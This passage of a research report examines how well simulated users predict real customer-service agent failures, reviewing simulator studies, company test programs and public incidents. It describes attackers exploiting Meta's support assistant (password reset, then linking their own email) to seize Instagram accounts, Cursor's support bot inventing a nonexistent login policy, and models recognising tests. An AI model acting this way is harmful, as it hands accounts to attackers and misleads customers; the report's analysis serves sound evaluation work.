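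The choice of simulator can affect an agent's score as much as many planted faults do. In the same study, GPT-4o's success rate on all 115 shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *GAUGE* (2026), the average score for one set of agents was 0.32 with a Claude Sonnet model as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tried several simulators with an agent running on GPT-5.5. The main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points.

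### Error-free and still unrepresentative

A simulator can follow its script almost perfectly and still be a poor substitute for real customers. Shi and colleagues checked the simulated customers in their bank using two conversations for each of the 97 tasks. Two annotators with customer service experience labelled every customer message. They found errors that could make even a perfect agent fail, such as invented identity details or contradictory requirements, in only 4 of the 194 conversations (2.1%). The rate in τ-Trait's audit was 28.0%, but its simulated customers had to act out difficult personalities.

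Because the error rate is low, simulator mistakes probably do not explain many of the failures in the bank. The low rate does not show that the customers were realistic, because the annotators judged each message against the script, whereas realism depends on how often each kind of message occurs. Simulated customers who always wrote clearly and answered every question in full would make no errors, but they would never test how the agent handles a vague request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack colloquial language, imperfect grammar, ambiguity and differences in expertise.

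Judging conversations one at a time can miss this problem. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers who compared conversations rated the best model's almost as realistic as real ones, yet a classifier told the two apart with 97.7% accuracy. The model had written both sides of its conversations, so some of the clues may have come from the support agent's messages. When the classifier judged single customer messages in real conversations, it was 77.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

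A coherence check can favour an unrealistic simulator. In the same study, an automatic judge gave the customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and the real customers 4.52, but the volunteers found GPT-4o-mini's conversations the least realistic.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared whole populations. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations between real people and AI assistants, extracted each person's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described how each user made requests, gave background, responded and so on. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical:

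| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce some behaviours of real users, including terse messages and blunt, businesslike exchanges. It also added thanks, greetings and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed. Many of the simulators behaved alike, so using several adds less variety than you would expect from their number. Mixing the two best general-purpose models brought the simulated population only slightly closer to real users.

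Some of the distance may come from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users had been talking to different assistants, and people write differently when an assistant asks more questions or makes more mistakes. The conversations also involved no tools or company policies, so the distances can't be applied directly to customer service.

Polished customers might even give a test away, since recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

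### What patients and models fail to tell each other

The difference between simulated and real users was larger in a trial of medical advice led by researchers at Oxford. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and circumstances. The participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

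| Who answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% |
| People using another source | 47.0% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% |

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in at most 44.2%, no better than people using other sources. All three models are now old, so these percentages don't describe current ones. The comparison still shows that a model's knowledge and a simulated conversation can both be poor predictors of what happens when people use the model.

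Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. People often gave the model only part of the scenario. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but left out where the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion. In chained faults like this, an incomplete description leads to wrong advice.

The second loss came after the model answered. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants named one in their final answers only about half as often. Many people therefore saw a correct suggestion and did not use it, perhaps because it appeared alongside wrong ones. Describing symptoms better would not be enough to fix this.

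The simulated patients lost information too, but much less. Their final score does not show whether they described the symptoms more fully, recognised the right suggestion more often, or both. The human participants were again playing a role, and a real patient could describe their pain without relying on a written description. Real patients may also be more frightened, or not know which symptoms matter.

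### Too few faults, and too few combinations

A simulator that rarely makes a mistake can distort even a test of a single fault. Mei Davis's shop agent usually copes with an old order record unless the request is also vague. With the invented failure rates from the section on hostile text, it fails in 1% of conversations with neither fault, 2% with either one and 60% with both. Suppose that 20% of real customers make vague requests and that simulated customers never do. A tester who plants only the old record would measure these failure rates:

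| Customers | Current record | Old record | Apparent effect of the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all name the order | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Real, 20% are vague | 1.2% | 13.6% | 12.4 points |

In the simulated test, old records would seem to hardly matter. With real customers, one in five of the "single-fault" conversations already contains a second fault, so the interaction between faults affects the result even though the tester didn't plan for it.

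When both faults come from the customer, a simulator that shows each one too rarely will underrepresent the combination even more. Suppose 20% of people are vague, 30% fail to correct the agent's mistakes, and the two habits are independent. Then 6% of conversations contain both. A simulator that shows each habit half as often produces both in only 1.5% of conversations, a quarter of the real rate.

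Matching the frequency of each habit would not be enough either, because a simulator could still get wrong how often the habits occur together. Suppose that 20% of customers are vague and 20% never correct mistakes. If the habits are independent, 4% of customers have both, but if the same hurried people have both, the figure is 20%. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index compares the average of each habit separately, so it would give simulators of these two populations the same score on these habits. The method of Mehri and colleagues describes all of a user's behaviour together, so it could in principle tell the simulators apart.

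Some evidence suggests that simulated people are too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared answers to psychiatric questionnaires from real people and from patients simulated by 17 models. Among respondents with the same total score, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real ones. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas two real people with the same total can have different symptoms. An agent tested on these patients would rarely encounter someone with two severe symptoms and no others. Larger models and changes to the prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

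A tester can add the missing faults to the simulation. *VeriSim* (2026), for instance, adds communication noise to simulated patients. For Davis's shop, the tester would have the simulated customer make vague requests in half of the conversations, then weight the results for vague and clear requests by how often each occurs in practice. The experiment with GPT-5-mini suggests checking the transcripts too, because a simulator may overdo or ignore an instruction.

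People can check whether the conclusions hold. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running the full set of tests with simulators and having people complete a smaller set with both easy and hard tasks. To check an interaction, people would need to attempt all four conditions, again in large numbers. Participants following a script can't provide the weights, because they don't show how often real customers are vague, or how often their order records are old at the same time.

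## Agents in service: production records and public incidents

Companies that run agents have records of real conversations, which could show how often customers are vague and how often order records are out of date. They publish very little of this data. The public evidence consists mainly of tests that companies run on their own agents and mistakes that reached a court or the news.

None of the evidence in this section comes from controlled tests that combined faults. The company tests mostly give agents sound inputs and look for mistakes. In the public incidents, one fault may have caused another, but the records usually lack the detail to prove it.

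### Four failures in 35 company agents

Yellow.ai runs a platform that other companies use for customer-service agents. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a program that Yellow.ai uses to test and repair these agents' standing instructions. A language model turns a company's requirements into test conversations, each with prewritten customer messages, prewritten tool results and conditions for passing. When an agent fails a test, the program rewrites the part of the instructions that seems responsible and tries again.

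Chaitanya and Gundakaram applied it to 35 agents that handle subscriptions, billing disputes and similar work. They sorted the failures into four types, which resemble some of those found in laboratory tests:

| Failure | Share | Example | Similar laboratory finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool call | 34% | Doesn't check who the customer is | Trusts an unchecked report (TIPER) |
| Collapsed steps | 28% | Hands the customer to a human without trying the self-service steps | Stops before listing all the options (TIPER) |
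| Broken rule | 22% | Reveals the names of internal variables | Breaks a business rule (Aegis) |
| Reordered steps | 16% | Asks why the customer is cancelling before checking eligibility | None; many tests score only the final result |

The list doesn't include the most common mistake in Xu and colleagues' 30 failures, in which the agent accepted a corrupted value and used it in later steps. The omission doesn't show that such mistakes are rare in service, because the prewritten tool results match the format the agent expects, and Chaitanya and Gundakaram acknowledge that PRISM doesn't test unexpected values unless someone adds them.

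The shares also come from draft instructions before any repair, so they describe agents that were not yet in service. Chaitanya and Gundakaram don't explain how they chose the 35 agents or how many failures they counted.

After the repairs, PRISM repeated every agent's tests daily for three weeks. Of the 735 runs, 728 had no failures, which Chaitanya and Gundakaram call 99% production reliability. But no customers took part, and the program had already rewritten the instructions until the agents passed these same tests. TIPER's final test, by contrast, used tasks that were not part of the search.

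The 99% figure is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only 34 of the 35 agents (97%) ever passed all their tests. If the remaining agent had kept failing, its 21 daily runs alone would have exceeded the seven failing runs on record. Perhaps someone later repaired it or dropped the test.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the seven failing runs to drift, or changes in the model's behaviour over time. Chance could explain them equally well. The daily runs contained about 38,000 test conversations, so a random failure in one of every 5,000 would be enough to produce seven failing runs. Repeating each failed test immediately, with the same instructions, would help distinguish a lasting change from a random failure.

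### Ten categories from complaints and simulations

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes how one team used simulated users to find faults in its own chat system, which works mainly in Brazilian Portuguese. The team began with five types of failure that it knew from production. After ten rounds of simulated conversations, it added five more to cover failures that didn't fit. It then reviewed about 200 failures by hand, and the last eight rounds produced no new types.

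Maiorano reports how often each type occurred among 224 simulated failures:

| Known from production | Failures | Added after simulations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over 25 seconds to reply | 41 | Pursues the wrong goal | 69 |
| Forgets or contradicts earlier conversation | 24 | Gives a generic reply | 54 |
| Sends the request to the wrong component | 6 | Simulated user acts out of character | 21 |
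| Invents facts | 2 | Doesn't provide requested information | 5 |
| Shows internal code | 0 | Doesn't carry out or guide an action | 2 |
| **Total** | **73** | **Total** | **151** |

The failure types known from production account for only a third of the simulated failures, and two of them are almost absent from the simulation. The team may have fixed those problems, or the simulated users may not have asked the questions that trigger them. Maiorano says that wrong goals and generic replies are also the most common complaints from real users, but gives no counts. The study has no data linking simulated failure rates to customer satisfaction or support tickets.

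The agent also failed to act more often than the labels show. In the latest round, it didn't achieve the goal in 6 of 15 tasks that required an action, or in 3 of 13 that required finding something out and then acting on it. Only two failures have the label for actions. In one example, the simulated user asked which option had the highest score and then asked the agent to apply it. The agent replied that the user could do this in the settings panel, and Maiorano classes the failure as pursuing the wrong goal.

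The share of conversations that passed rose from 57% to 70% in about two weeks, which Maiorano credits to repairs guided by the tests. But the team ran the test nine times on the last day, and the second-to-last run also scored 57%. With 108 conversations, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance may explain part of the rise. The final run was the only one of 21 that met all the conditions for release.

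### Testing the model instead of the product

A test can also fail to show how a product behaves because it reaches the model through a different interface. *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a test in which experts, including election officials, rated half of leading models' answers to common election questions inaccurate. The testers used interfaces meant for software developers, and they note that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A public chatbot may add its own instructions, a web search or a filter, any of which could prevent an error or introduce one.

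Similar error rates would not prove that the two versions behave alike, because the errors could fall on different questions. A tester would need to ask both versions each question several times and compare the answers question by question. PRISM partly avoids the problem by including the platform's own instructions in its tests, but it still runs them outside the live service.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

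Public incidents involve the real product, but usually little of its input becomes public. A relatively well-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

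The ruling quotes part of the chatbot's reply from a screenshot. It doesn't give Moffatt's question word for word, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The reply linked to a page on bereavement travel. The airline submitted an image of what the tribunal took to be that page, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. The ruling gives no date for the image, so the page's wording might have been different when Moffatt asked.

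The cause is therefore unknown. The chatbot may have used an outdated page, misread the current one or repeated an answer that an employee had written. It may not have run on a language model, since the conversation predates the release of ChatGPT.

Moffatt also phoned the airline about the discount on the day of the first booking. The tribunal found no evidence that the employee on the call said whether Moffatt could apply later. A warning from the employee might have prevented the loss, but the lack of one was not a fault in the chatbot's input.

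### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, Cursor, a programming assistant made by Anysphere, had a software fault that logged some customers out when they switched between machines. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who contacted support got an email from "Sam" calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. Sam was an AI program, and the policy didn't exist. The email said customers were limited to "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which quoted it from a Reddit post that is no longer online.

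Anysphere's cofounder Michael Truell apologised and said the company had recently changed the security of login sessions. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces his statement and a report that the logouts apparently came from a timing error on slow connections.

These were chained faults, since the logouts prompted the questions that Sam answered wrongly. Sam may also have read a note about the security change and inferred a rule from it, or it may have invented the rule from the question alone. Neither the published accounts nor the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* includes the customers' full emails, Sam's instructions or the documents it could read. Anysphere could test whether the note contributed by giving Sam the same emails with and without it.

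### Meta's account-recovery assistant

A more recent case involved Meta's AI Support Assistant, launched in March 2026 to resolve account problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). By early June, attackers had used it to take over Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. Roth (2026), in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot*, puts the likely number at 20,225, citing a notice Meta filed with the state of Maine.

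Some of the inputs are public because videos of the attack circulated on Telegram. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, the attackers started a password reset for someone else's account and then asked the assistant to link a new email address to that account. In some cases, the assistant reportedly sent the verification code to the attacker's address.

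Both steps are common in legitimate account recovery. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that Meta had advertised its AI system as able to spot takeovers from several changes that "in isolation, look harmless". The videos don't show whether the attack needed both steps, because linking an address without proof of ownership might have been enough by itself.

Meta blamed a bug for the account takeovers. If the software behind the assistant failed to check who owned the account, the attack may have had little to do with how the language model interpreted the request. Outsiders also can't tell when the problem ended. Meta said on a Monday that it had fixed the fault, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and people in the Telegram groups claimed the attack still worked.

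### What a file of failures leaves out

Measuring how two faults interact requires comparing four conditions, which are neither fault, each fault alone, and both together. An incident is a single conversation in one of these conditions, and the public rarely learns enough about its inputs to know which one.

Even a company with a complete file of its failures could misjudge a combination. With the invented rates from the section on hostile text, 10,000 conversations at Mei Davis's shop would produce these failures:

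| Request | Order record | Conversations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the order | Current | 9,120 | 91 |
| Vague | Current | 480 | 10 |
| Names the order | Old | 380 | 8 |
| Vague | Old | 20 | 12 |

The agent fails in 12 of the 20 conversations that contain both faults, compared with 1% or 2% of the others. Only about a tenth of all failures involve both faults, so the combination would look unimportant if only the failures were counted.

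Most companies don't have a complete record of their agents' failures, because some are never reported. Customers complain when a shop wrongly refuses a refund, but few would report being paid twice. If the 12 failures in the last row were all second refunds, the shop might have received no complaints about them. Public records leave out even more failures. Air Canada's mistake is well known because Moffatt kept a screenshot and took the airline to a tribunal.

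### What a log must keep

A company can investigate further if it saves enough to replay a conversation with each fault removed. For the wrong return that followed Davis's vague request and an old order record, the log would have to contain:

- Davis's messages exactly as they arrived, before any spelling correction, with the audio if she spoke
- everything the model read on each turn, including any summary of the earlier conversation
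- the model's version and settings, its instructions, the tool descriptions and any active filters
- each search query, with the full text and date of every page it returned
- each tool call and its raw result, with times, errors and repeated attempts
- a copy of the shop's database and documents from the start of the conversation, plus any later changes
- the correct version of each faulty input, such as the current order record
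- the final result and anything the shop learned later, such as a complaint or a second refund

The database copy is necessary because removing a fault can change what the agent does next. With a current order record, the agent identifies its mistake and looks up Davis's other order. It never made that call in the original conversation, so a recording of that conversation's tool results has no reply for it. PRISM's tests have a similar limit. Each test stores only one reply per tool, so looking up the second order would return the record for the first.

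Davis's replies can also change during the replay. If the agent asks a new question, a person or a simulator has to answer for her, and a simulator may give more information than she would have.

The model may also have changed since the original conversation. Maiorano used the same judge model throughout the dogfooding study but could not rule out updates by its provider. A company should therefore replay a failure soon after it happens, several times, and with all the original faults present. If the failure doesn't recur, removing faults one at a time can't reveal its cause.

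Finally, the company should keep equally detailed logs of a random sample of all conversations, whether or not anyone complained. The sample would show how often each fault occurs, how often faults combine and how often the agent copes with them. Such logs contain addresses and payment details, so the company would have to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.
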